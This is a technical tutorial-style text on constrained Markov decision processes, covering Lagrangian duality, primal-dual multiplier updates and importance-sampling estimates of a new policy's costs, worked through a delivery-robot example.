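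With K constraints on long-run average costs, some policy that maximises long-run average reward is stationary and uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one, so it randomises in at most K states. Ross (1989) proved this in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* for finitely many states and actions, assuming that under every deterministic policy the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved the same bound on extra actions for discounted problems that have a feasible policy. They allow countably many states and compact action sets, such as a closed range of speeds, with continuous transition probabilities and upper semicontinuous rewards.

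*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same counting argument to show that maximising the CVaR of the long-run reward, rather than its mean, requires randomising in at most one state.

The policy can also be chosen at random before the episode starts. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) study undiscounted processes that, like the robot's, end in an absorbing state. They prove that, under mild conditions and with non-negative costs, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. For example, the robot can use "always slow" for 90% of its deliveries and "always fast" for the other 10%. For average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound by counting only the independent limits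 among those that bind at the optimum.

A stationary policy with one randomised state may randomise forever, because the agent can keep returning to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore give a second kind of optimal policy, which is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, randomisation adds at most K actions in total. Ross shows that when there is a single limit on an average, a round-robin schedule without randomness is also optimal. For the robot, this would mean nine slow deliveries and then a fast one, repeated. The designer who objected to random speeding may find this easier to accept, although there is still no reason specific to the tenth delivery for making it fast.

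### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge for exceeding it and a credit for staying below it:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λb is a constant, and the rest is the return of an ordinary MDP with reward R − λC. Any method for ordinary MDPs can maximise it. The result is the dual function

D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ)

A feasible policy has J_C ≤ b, so its Lagrangian is at least its return for every λ ≥ 0. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. The duality gap is the difference between the minimized bound and the best feasible return.

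For the robot, J = p + 2pq and J_C = pq, so

L = p + (2 − λ)pq + 0.1λ

| λ | Policy that maximises L | J | J_C | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shortcut, always fast | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | shortcut, always fast | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | shortcut, any mixture of speeds | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | shortcut, always slow | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |

The lowest value of D is 1.2, at λ = 2. This equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises when the cost limit b is raised slightly. The best return is 1 + 2b, so the rate is two units of return per unit of cost.

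Each flow equation also has a multiplier, which corresponds to the value of its state. Methods that estimate state-distribution ratios rely on this duality between frequencies and values.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a CMDP has no duality gap, even with continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). This holds even though a CMDP is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown, under suitable conditions, that there is no gap between a linear program for countably many states and its dual.

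Let v(b) be the best return when the cost return is limited to b. The function v is concave because occupancy measures can be averaged. If we average the occupancy measures of optimal policies for two different limits, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's return is halfway between the two best returns, and its cost return is at most halfway between the two limits. So v at the halfway limit is at least the average of v at the two original limits.

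For every point on a concave curve there is a straight line that touches the curve there and never falls below it elsewhere. Let λ* be the slope of the line at b. Every policy π then satisfies

J(π) ≤ v(J_C(π)) ≤ v(b) + λ*(J_C(π) − b)

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ v(b) for every policy π. The upper bound D(λ*) is therefore no higher than the best feasible return, and the gap is zero. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line, which would make λ* infinite.

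A cost limit of zero fails Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The robot's duality gap is still zero at b = 0, but every λ ≥ 2 minimises D. For any λ above 2, the only best policy is to always drive slowly on the shortcut, which is also the best policy with zero cost. A fixed penalty therefore works for the robot when the limit is zero, though not when it is 0.1.

The argument works only if every averaged occupancy measure comes from some policy. If the robot may only use deterministic policies, its best feasible return drops to 1.0. The lowest value of D stays at 1.2, because at every λ some deterministic policy maximises L. This leaves a gap of 0.2 that no multiplier can close.

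A neural network can represent many policies but usually not all of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the effect of this restriction. Suppose that for every policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities in each state differ from it by at most ε in total. Then the lowest value of the network's dual function is at most

(B_0 + ΛB) · ε/(1 − γ)

below the true optimum. Here B_0 and B bound the reward and cost of one step, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 makes the last factor equal to 1, so the network must be quite accurate if the horizon is long. Paternain and colleagues also admit that most networks in use do not satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of the action distribution and sometimes its variance.

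An experiment tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Maximising the Lagrangian exactly at each update practically eliminated the gap, while taking one gradient step per update reduced it more slowly. Grouping neighbouring cells and forcing the policy to act the same way throughout each group widened the gap, and with very large groups the agent never learned a successful route.

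Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability in the model is known only to lie in an interval, and rewards and costs are evaluated in the worst case. The example has a positive gap, which disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

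### Why the right price can select the wrong policy

At λ = 2, slow and fast driving are equally good, just as they are under a fixed penalty of 2. Every policy that always takes the shortcut is therefore optimal for the penalised reward, including the one that always drives fast, whose cost is ten times the limit. A standard method returns a deterministic policy here. If it picks "always slow", the robot gives up 0.2 of return, and if it picks "always fast", the robot breaks the limit.

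In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain why such ties are common. Every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. With the multiplier fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if every optimal policy for the constrained problem randomises, those policies must tie with a deterministic one at the optimal multiplier.

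In one example, an agent patrols three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. From R0 it can move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If time at R0 earns a reward of 1, no fixed rewards for time at R1 and R2 make this policy the only optimal one. If both rewards are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at R0, which leaves too little for the other two. If the larger reward is above 1, the best policy stays at that location forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal, so the rewards don't distinguish this policy from any other.

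### The multiplier update and its oscillation

A learning agent does not know the best λ in advance and adjusts it as it goes. Let π_k be a policy that maximises L for the current multiplier λ_k. The update is

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α(J_C(π_k) − b))

where α > 0 is a step size. The price rises when the policy is too costly and falls when the policy has cost to spare. The rule amounts to gradient descent on D. Near λ_k, and as long as the same policy stays best, D changes at the rate −(J_C(π_k) − b), so a step in the opposite direction lowers it. D is convex even when the original problem is not, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ. Gradient descent therefore has no false minimum to get stuck in.

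The multiplier approaches the right value, but the policy may not settle. If the robot starts at λ = 1.95 with α = 1, it drives fast, at a cost of 1, and λ rises by 0.9 to 2.85. It then drives slowly, at no cost, for nine updates, and λ falls by 0.1 each time until it is back at 1.95 and the cycle repeats. Over the ten updates, the average cost is 0.1 and the average return is 1.2. Both averages are right, but each individual policy is either far over the limit or too cautious. A smaller α narrows the range of λ, but the robot still alternates between one fast policy and nine slow ones.

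Paternain and colleagues prove that the update brings the dual function D close to the optimum within a bounded number of steps, but this doesn't guarantee that the policies are optimal. In the robot's cycle, D stays within 0.1 of the optimum throughout, although no policy in the cycle is optimal.

Fully maximising the Lagrangian before every update is expensive. Primal-dual methods instead take a small step on the policy and a small step on the multiplier each time. Achiam and colleagues used a method of this kind as a baseline for their own. With p fixed at 1, the robot's updates are

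q ← q + α(2 − λ)

λ ← λ + α(q − 0.1)

Both right-hand sides use the old values. The robot speeds more often while λ is below 2, and λ rises while q is above 0.1. The pair (q, λ) therefore circles the solution (0.1, 2). Each step multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so it spirals slowly outwards until q reaches 0 or 1.

The policy also lags behind the multiplier. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs on the patrol problem, the multiplier for R1 passed its critical value of 1 after about 382,000 iterations, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger. When the agent could immediately use the best policy for the current multipliers, it switched at the same update in which the multiplier passed 1.

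### Averaging, regularisation and memory

The simplest remedy is to keep all the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode. For the robot's cycle, this gives a fast delivery one time in ten. We have to average over whole episodes, because averaging the action probabilities would turn (0.2, 0.5) and (1, 0.1) into a policy with a cost of 0.18. Storing thousands of neural networks is impractical, and averaging their weights into one network doesn't preserve the return or keep the cost within the limit. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, add that a robot ultimately runs a single policy, so they want a guarantee for the last iterate, which is the final policy that training produces.

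Regularisation makes the last iterate settle by removing the ties. The usual method adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian. The entropy term favours some randomness over none, so one mixture of speeds becomes strictly best. The other term pulls the price gently towards zero:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ατ)λ + α(J_C − b))

These changes also shift the solution. Once λ converges, J_C = b + τλ, which is above the limit b. With τ = 0.01, the robot settles at q ≈ 0.12. With τ = 0.001, it settles at about 0.102, but the smaller τ damps the oscillation more slowly. Training against a stricter limit corrects the bias. At τ = 0.01, a limit of 0.079 brings q down to about 0.099.

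In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved that the policies of a regularised method of this kind converge to an optimal constrained policy at a sublinear rate. They also studied optimistic updates, which add a correction based on the change between the last two gradients. When the policy and multipliers circle their target, the correction damps this motion. Both then converge at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues also achieves last-iterate convergence, but it regularises each step relative to the result of the previous one, so the problem itself does not change.

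Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the policy. Their agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward to learn a policy π(a | s, λ) that depends on both the state and the multiplier. After training, it keeps updating λ from the rewards it collects, so λ tracks how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. For the robot, λ rises by 0.9α after a fast delivery and falls by 0.1α after a slow one, which produces the same schedule as Ross's round-robin.

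Their guarantee covers long-run averages and assumes Slater's condition, costs that never differ from the limit by more than some B, and an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average cost in each period between updates. The running average then meets every limit with probability one, and the expected average reward is within αB²/2 of the best possible. They tested the method on a patrol of four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. However, the guarantee does little to prevent short-term violations, because the agent can break a limit for a while and make up for it later.

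Other methods put the accumulated cost itself into the state, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires do. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a bounded penalty that changes smoothly with this cost. An earlier method instead makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget, to rule out violations almost surely. The bounded penalty keeps the value functions bounded, which the 2026 paper's analysis of average performance needs, but it allows temporary violations.

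### How many episodes a guarantee takes

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the number of episodes needed depends on how strictly the final policy must meet the limit. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals, both of which require a return within ε of the best feasible one, with high probability. Approximate satisfaction allows a cost return of up to b + ε, and strict satisfaction allows at most b.

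Their setting has S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, one limit, and known rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The agent learns the transition probabilities by acting. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

SAH³/ε² episodes for approximate satisfaction

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for strict satisfaction

where ζ is the slack, the largest amount by which any policy stays below the limit. The bound for approximate satisfaction matches the known minimum for MDPs without any limit, so the limit makes learning no harder in this sense. The bound for strict satisfaction matches a minimum that holds even for an agent with a simulator that it can start in any state.

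The extra factor H²/ζ² comes from a safety margin. To be sure of meeting the limit b despite estimation errors, the algorithm aims for b − Δ. The margin reduces the return by at most HΔ/ζ, because mixing in the safest policy with weight Δ/ζ is enough to lower the cost by Δ. To keep this loss below ε, Δ must be about εζ/H, and the algorithm must estimate costs to that accuracy. Replacing ε with Δ in the first bound gives the second.

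The robot has H = 2 and ζ = 0.1, so the factor is 400. With a zero-cost limit, the slack is zero and the bound is infinite. The algorithm for strict satisfaction also takes ζ as an input, so whoever runs it has to know the slack beforehand.

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it used. The mixture's guarantee follows from a sum of violations in which cautious episodes offset those that exceed the limit. Individual policies in the mixture may therefore break the limit, and so may the agent while it learns.

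Guarantees for the last policy currently require many more episodes. Tran and colleagues combine a regularised update with optimistic estimates, which encourage exploration by being favourable where data are scarce. (This optimism is unrelated to the gradient correction of the same name.) They assume Slater's condition and a policy class that can follow the ideal updates closely. They also assume that transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in known features, or a more general condition of the same type. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. The last policy misses the best return and the limit by at most a multiple of ε plus an error for the imperfect policy class.

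| Method | Policy returned | Excess cost allowed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and Yang, approximate | mixture | ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | mixture | none | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Tran and colleagues, all past episodes reused | last one | order of ε | grows as 1/ε⁶ |
| Tran and colleagues, fresh episodes for each update | last one | order of ε | grows as 1/ε¹⁰ |

Tran and colleagues' rates apply to a finite CMDP with an exact policy class and omit all factors other than ε. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 64 if the agent reuses old episodes, compared with 4 for the mixture. This 1/ε⁶ rate still improves on an earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues (2024), which by Tran and colleagues' count implied 1/ε¹⁴, mainly because it let the largest allowed multiplier grow as ε shrank. Zuo and colleagues (2026) also reach 1/ε⁶. The best known lower bound is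 1/ε², so it is unclear how much of the difference is unavoidable. On a small synthetic problem, Tran and colleagues found that regularisation greatly reduced the oscillation of the last policy, but they did not test it with neural networks.

### Every update needs a cost estimate

The multiplier update contains J_C(π_k), the cost return of the current policy. A linear program computes this number from the model, but a learning agent has to estimate it for a policy that changes after every update.

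Fresh episodes give an unbiased estimate but take time. If the robot follows a policy with a true cost return of 0.1, the average over n deliveries has a standard error of 0.3/√n. The robot must make 900 deliveries to reduce this error to 0.01, and 1,000 updates at that accuracy would take 900,000 deliveries. With a less accurate estimate, λ moves up and down with the noise, and the policy changes in response.

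Reusing old episodes reduces the need for new ones, and Tran and colleagues show that it can work under their assumptions about the environment. But a plain average over old episodes can make the update wrong. Suppose the robot has a log from the policy with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, whose cost return is 0.1, and then raises p to 0.8. The average cost in the log equals the limit, so the update doesn't change λ. The new policy's cost return is 0.4, so with α = 1 the update should have raised λ by 0.3.

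## Why data from one policy misjudge another policy's costs

Off-policy evaluation has to adjust the average cost in a log to account for the change of policy. The usual corrections are right on average, but their estimates of rare costs can be so noisy that a log of ordinary length is almost useless.

Suppose the robot's log comes from a cautious policy π with p = 0.1 and q = 0.1, which has a cost return of 0.01. Its engineers want to check a bolder policy π′ with p = 0.5 and q = 0.5 before they use it. The true cost return of π′ is 0.25, two and a half times the limit of 0.1, but the engineers have only the log to estimate it from.

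### An exact formula for the difference

The cost advantages of the old policy, averaged over the states that the new policy visits, give the exact difference between the two cost returns. To see why, take a trajectory produced by π′ and add up the discounted changes in the old policy's value function along it:

Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (γV_C^π(s_{t+1}) − V_C^π(s_t)) = −V_C^π(s_0)

Every value after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so only the first is left. Both policies start from μ, so the right-hand side averages to −J_C(π). Adding this sum to the costs along the trajectory gives

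J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E_{π′}[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t ( C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γV_C^π(s_{t+1}) − V_C^π(s_t) ) ]

Averaged over the next state, the first two terms in the inner bracket are Q_C^π(s_t, a_t). The bracket is therefore the cost advantage A_C^π(s_t, a_t). Collecting the visits to each state, as in the formula for the return, then gives

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_C^π(s, a)

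Kakade and Langford (2002) proved this performance difference identity for rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply values by 1 − γ, but the formula is the same because the factor appears on both sides.

For the robot, the expected number of visits to each state replaces d^π′/(1 − γ). Under the old policy, the advantages at the junction are 0.09 for the shortcut and −0.01 for the main road. On the shortcut, they are 0.9 for driving fast and −0.1 for driving slowly.

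| State | Visits under π′ | Average advantage of the actions π′ takes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.24, which is the difference between 0.25 and 0.01.

The engineers can estimate the advantages from the log, at least for actions that occur often enough. They also know π′(a | s), but not d^π′, which also depends on the environment. If they use the log's 0.1 visits to the shortcut instead of the new policy's 0.5, the sum is 0.08 and they estimate the new policy's cost return at 0.09, so it appears to meet the limit.

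Two policies can visit the same states with different frequencies, a problem Kakade and Langford call a measure mismatch. Costs estimated with the old policy's state distribution are accurate only if the new policy is very close to the old one. Larger changes require the new policy's distribution. Achiam and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to check cost limits at every policy update.

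### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling avoids d^π′. It is an old statistical technique for computing an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each sample is weighted by its importance ratio, so outcomes that are rarer in the data than under the target distribution count for more. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) compares several ways of applying it to policies.

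Let X(τ) be the total discounted cost of a trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing by the trajectory's probability under π gives

J_C(π′) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π′) X(τ) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) · w(τ) · X(τ), where w(τ) = Pr(τ | π′)/Pr(τ | π)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories of π, which the engineers have. The weight w(τ) seems to require the transition probabilities, but these cancel:

w(τ) = [μ(s_0) π′(a_0 | s_0) P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) π′(a_1 | s_1) …] / [μ(s_0) π(a_0 | s_0) P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) π(a_1 | s_1) …] = Π_t π′(a_t | s_t)/π(a_t | s_t)

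The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so μ and P appear in both probabilities and cancel when one is divided by the other. This leaves one ratio per decision, which the engineers can compute without a model of the environment.

The average of w(τ)X(τ) over the logged episodes is an unbiased estimate of J_C(π′) if π can produce every costly trajectory that π′ can. Precup and colleagues make the stronger assumption that π gives every action a positive probability in every state.

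| Trajectory | Probability under π | Probability under π′ | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Shortcut, slow | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.78 | 0 |
| Shortcut, fast | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 | 1 |

Under π the weights average to 1. The costly trajectory contributes 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the estimate, and the other two contribute nothing, so the estimate is right on average.

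### One costly delivery in a hundred

In a single episode the estimator equals 25 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.01 × 25² − 0.25² = 6.19. The standard error over n episodes is the square root of 6.19/n, so the engineers need about 9,900 episodes to bring it down to 0.025. If they ran the new policy itself, the variance would be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, and they would need only 300 episodes for the same standard error.

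With 100 logged episodes, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.25. One costly delivery gives the correct value, 0.25, and two give 0.5. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the log contains no costly deliveries, in which case the estimate is zero.

A zero estimate is particularly misleading because it looks perfectly accurate. Every product w(τ)X(τ) in such a log is zero, so the sample variance and the computed standard error are zero too. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) likewise traces the large variance of importance sampling to rare events.

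Confidence intervals exist that do not rely on the sample variance. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the estimator. With probability 1 − δ the error is at most

range · √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The robot's estimator ranges from 0 to 25. With 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is 3.4, even though no policy can cost the robot more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 115,000 episodes. Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations in practice. For the robot, a normal approximation gives an interval of zero width in 37% of logs.

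The same missing event also lowers the estimated return. The true return of π′ is 1, but if the log contains no fast run, the estimate is about 0.25 on average, since only the slow runs on the shortcut contribute. An agent that underestimates a return may pass up a good policy, but one that underestimates a cost return may adopt a policy that breaks the limit.

Choosing the new policy from the same log makes its cost estimate less reliable. Jiang and Li point out that importance sampling is unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the samples used to evaluate it. If the log contains no costly delivery, an optimiser will estimate that driving fast adds no cost. It therefore favours policies whose estimated costs are low by chance.

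The standard remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on the rest. This makes the estimate unbiased again but leaves fewer episodes for evaluation. If 50 of the 100 are left, the chance that they contain no costly delivery rises to 61%.

Jiang and Li tested a cautious rule of this kind on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The agent adopted a new policy only if its estimated return, minus a multiple of the standard error, was higher than the old policy's return. When the returns were estimated with importance sampling, the agent could not accept policies that differed much from the old one. When Jiang and Li deliberately supplied bad candidates, the agent became less safe as the multiple shrank. A similar rule for costs would add a multiple of the standard error to the estimated cost. If the log contains no costly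 deliveries, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the policy passes.

### Weighting each step separately

A cost in the first minute of an episode cannot depend on decisions made in the last, but the trajectory weight includes them all. Precup and colleagues' per-decision estimator, also called step-wise importance sampling, weights each cost only by the decisions up to that point. With ρ_t = π′(a_t | s_t)/π(a_t | s_t), it averages

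Σ_t γ^t · ρ_0 ρ_1 … ρ_t · C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Leaving out the later ratios does not change the expected value, because each has an average of 1 given what happened before it: Σ_a π(a | s) · π′(a | s)/π(a | s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) = 1.

Per-decision weighting makes no difference here, because the robot's cost comes with the last decision. Suppose the robot incurred a cost of 1 for turning into the shortcut. The trajectory weight of a delivery through the shortcut would then be 2.78 or 25, depending on the speed the robot chooses afterwards, while the per-decision weight would be 5 at either speed. Per-decision weighting would lower the variance from 6.69 to 2.25, because the choice of speed would no longer add noise.

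Weighting by step usually reduces variance, but it isn't guaranteed to. Each term of the sum has a variance no larger than before, but the sum itself can have a larger one. Suppose the robot pays a deposit of 1 on entering the shortcut and gets it back on leaving, so its total cost is always 0. The trajectory estimator is then always 0. The per-decision estimator gives 5 − 25 = −20 after a fast run and 5 − 2.78 = 2.22 after a slow one. Its average is still 0, but its variance is 4.4.

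### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted or self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights in the log instead of the number of episodes:

Σ_i w(τ_i) X(τ_i) / Σ_i w(τ_i)

A very large weight now also appears in the denominator, which reduces its effect. The result always lies between the smallest and largest observed costs, so the robot's estimate cannot exceed 1. The two estimators compare as follows for 100 episodes, nine of which are slow runs on the shortcut.

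| Costly deliveries in the log | Probability | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Self-normalisation reduces the overestimates but doesn't change the estimates from logs without a costly delivery. It also introduces bias. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the observed cost, which averages 0.01 rather than 0.25. As the log grows, the bias disappears and the estimate converges to the true value.

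For long logs, Liu and colleagues approximate the mean squared error as (1/n) E_π[w(τ)²(X(τ) − J_C(π′))²]. For the robot, the expectation is 3.58, so a standard error of 0.025 takes about 5,700 episodes. That is well below 9,900, but still 19 times as many as it would take by running the new policy itself.

Normalisation can be combined with step-wise (per-decision) weights, but the result depends on how the weights are normalised. Precup and colleagues tested their estimators on 100 random MDPs with 100 non-terminal states each. The self-normalised trajectory estimator did much better than the ordinary one, which was slow and noisy. To their surprise, the self-normalised per-decision estimator did rather badly. This may be because their formula divides by the sum of the weights over all steps, which gives an average reward per step instead of the total they wanted to estimate. If every reward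 is 1, for example, the estimate is 1 however long the episodes last.

Jiang and Li instead divide each step's terms by the average weight at that step, which preserves the total. They call this the most practical importance-sampling estimator for producing a single-number estimate.

### The weights grow with the number of decisions

Two decisions already produced a weight of 25. Suppose that a longer route gives the robot ten independent choices, and that π takes the risky option with probability 0.1 each time and π′ with probability 0.5. For one choice, the average squared ratio under π is

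0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × (5/9)² = 25/9 ≈ 2.78

For ten independent choices, the averages multiply, so the second moment of the trajectory weight is (25/9)^10, or about 27,000. The mean weight is still 1, and averaging the weights of 27,000 episodes estimates it with a standard error of about 1, as large as the mean itself.

The two policies produce almost entirely different trajectories. Under π′, 83% of episodes contain at least four risky choices, compared with only 1.3% under π. That 1.3% of the logged episodes therefore has to represent most of what π′ would do.

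Smaller changes of policy cause the same problem over longer episodes. If the new policy takes the risky option with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, the average squared ratio is 1.0044 for one choice and 1.05 over ten, which is harmless. Over 1,000 choices, a common episode length for simulated robots, it is 84.

Liu and colleagues call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. Step-wise weights help with early costs, but a cost at the last step is still multiplied by the whole product. Self-normalisation keeps each estimate within the range of observed costs, but Liu and colleagues construct an example in which the variance of the self-normalised estimate also grows exponentially.

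Much of this noise can be unnecessary. If the cost depends only on the tenth choice, and the first nine do not affect which options are available, the ratio for the tenth choice is enough. The ratios for the other nine average to 1, so including them only adds variance.

Weighting the visits to each state removes these extra factors:

J_C(π′) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s) π(a | s) · [d^π′(s)/d^π(s)] · [π′(a | s)/π(a | s)] · c(s, a)

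Here c(s, a) is the expected cost of one step. However long the episode is, the weight is the product of two ratios, one for the state distribution and one for the current action. On the robot's original route the weight is still 5 × 5 = 25, because only one path leads to the shortcut. The weights become smaller when many different trajectories pass through the same state.

Unlike the trajectory weight, the state-distribution ratio depends on the environment. If roadworks divert half of all main-road deliveries onto the shortcut, the robot reaches the shortcut in 55% of deliveries under π and 75% under π′, so the ratio is 0.75/0.55 ≈ 1.36. Without roadworks, the ratio is 5 for the same two policies. The action probabilities are the same in both cases, so the ratio cannot be calculated from them alone. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate it from observed transitions, which introduces additional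 errors.

### A limit for every unbiased estimator

Jiang and Li investigated whether a better estimator could avoid the large variance. They derived a Cramér–Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator in a given statistical model.

Their bound applies to what they call a discrete tree MDP, where the state is the entire history of observations and actions, so different histories never lead to the same state. Observations and actions are discrete, there is no discounting, and the reward or cost comes only at the end. The evaluator knows both policies but assumes nothing about the transition probabilities.

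For n logged episodes, the variance of an unbiased estimate of J_C(π′) is then at least

(1/n) Σ_{h,a} [Pr(h, a | π′)² / Pr(h, a | π)] · Var(V | h, a)

The sum runs over every history h and next action a, and includes a term for the draw of the first state. V is the expected final cost under π′ once the next observation is known. Its variance, Var(V | h, a), measures how much the expected final cost varies with that observation.

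Each term in the sum is the variance contributed by one history h and action a. About n · Pr(h, a | π) logged episodes pass through h and a, so their average outcome has variance Var(V | h, a)/(n · Pr(h, a | π)). The new policy's cost return weights this average by Pr(h, a | π′), which multiplies the variance by the square of that probability. Other episodes contain no information about what follows (h, a), because in a tree no other history leads there and the evaluator has assumed no similarity between branches. An unbiased estimator must be right on average for all possible transition probabilities, so it can't substitute a guess for missing data.

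The robot's problem is a tree, but the bound is zero because nothing in its environment is random. The zero bound is of limited use because someone who already knows that driving fast always costs 1 can calculate 0.25 without a log, and the bound gives no way to learn that cost from a log that contains no fast run.

Now suppose driving fast has a cost of 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected costs stay the same, but the cost of driving fast now has a variance of 1. The bound becomes 0.25²/0.01 = 6.25 per episode, so no unbiased estimator can reach a standard error of 0.025 with fewer than 10,000 episodes. Ordinary importance sampling needs 19,900, so a better unbiased estimator could reduce the data needed by about half at most. Testing the new policy directly would take 700 episodes.

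Suppose the final cost on the route with ten choices has variance v after every history. The last step alone then contributes about 27,000v to the bound, so the exponential growth comes from the problem itself and not just from importance sampling. The doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with learned values, reaches the bound when those values are exact.

Extra assumptions can reduce the bound. If different histories of the same length can lead to the same state, an evaluator can pool data from all of them, and Jiang and Li treat this easier case separately. They are reluctant to assume much more when the purpose is evaluation, because every additional assumption makes the estimate less credible. Their caution seems right for a safety check, because if an assumption fails in the costly states, the data that would reveal the failure are probably missing too.

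The bound does not apply to biased estimators, which can have much lower variance but introduce an error that is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that the mean squared error of any estimator, biased or not, must still grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. They add that many practical problems have a structure that makes them easier.

### Why caution makes costs harder to estimate

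A behaviour policy that avoids costs produces little data about them. The table shows how the robot's log changes as π becomes more cautious. Every row uses the same target, p = q = 0.5, a standard error of 0.025 and the original cost of 1 for every fast run.

| p and q in the log | Weight of a costly delivery | Episodes needed | Costly deliveries among them | Chance of none in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
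| 0.5 | 1 | 300 | 75 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 2,400 | 96 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 9,900 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 39,900 | 100 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 999,900 | 100 | 99% |

With ordinary importance sampling, the engineers need about the same number of costly deliveries to estimate the bolder policy's cost, however cautious the logging policy is. A more cautious policy spreads those deliveries over many more episodes, so collecting the data takes longer and does about as much harm overall.

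If each violation costs 1, a policy that meets a limit of 0.001 on expected cost per episode causes at most one violation per 1,000 episodes on average. The stricter the limit, the more episodes it takes to collect enough violations to estimate how often another policy would cause them.

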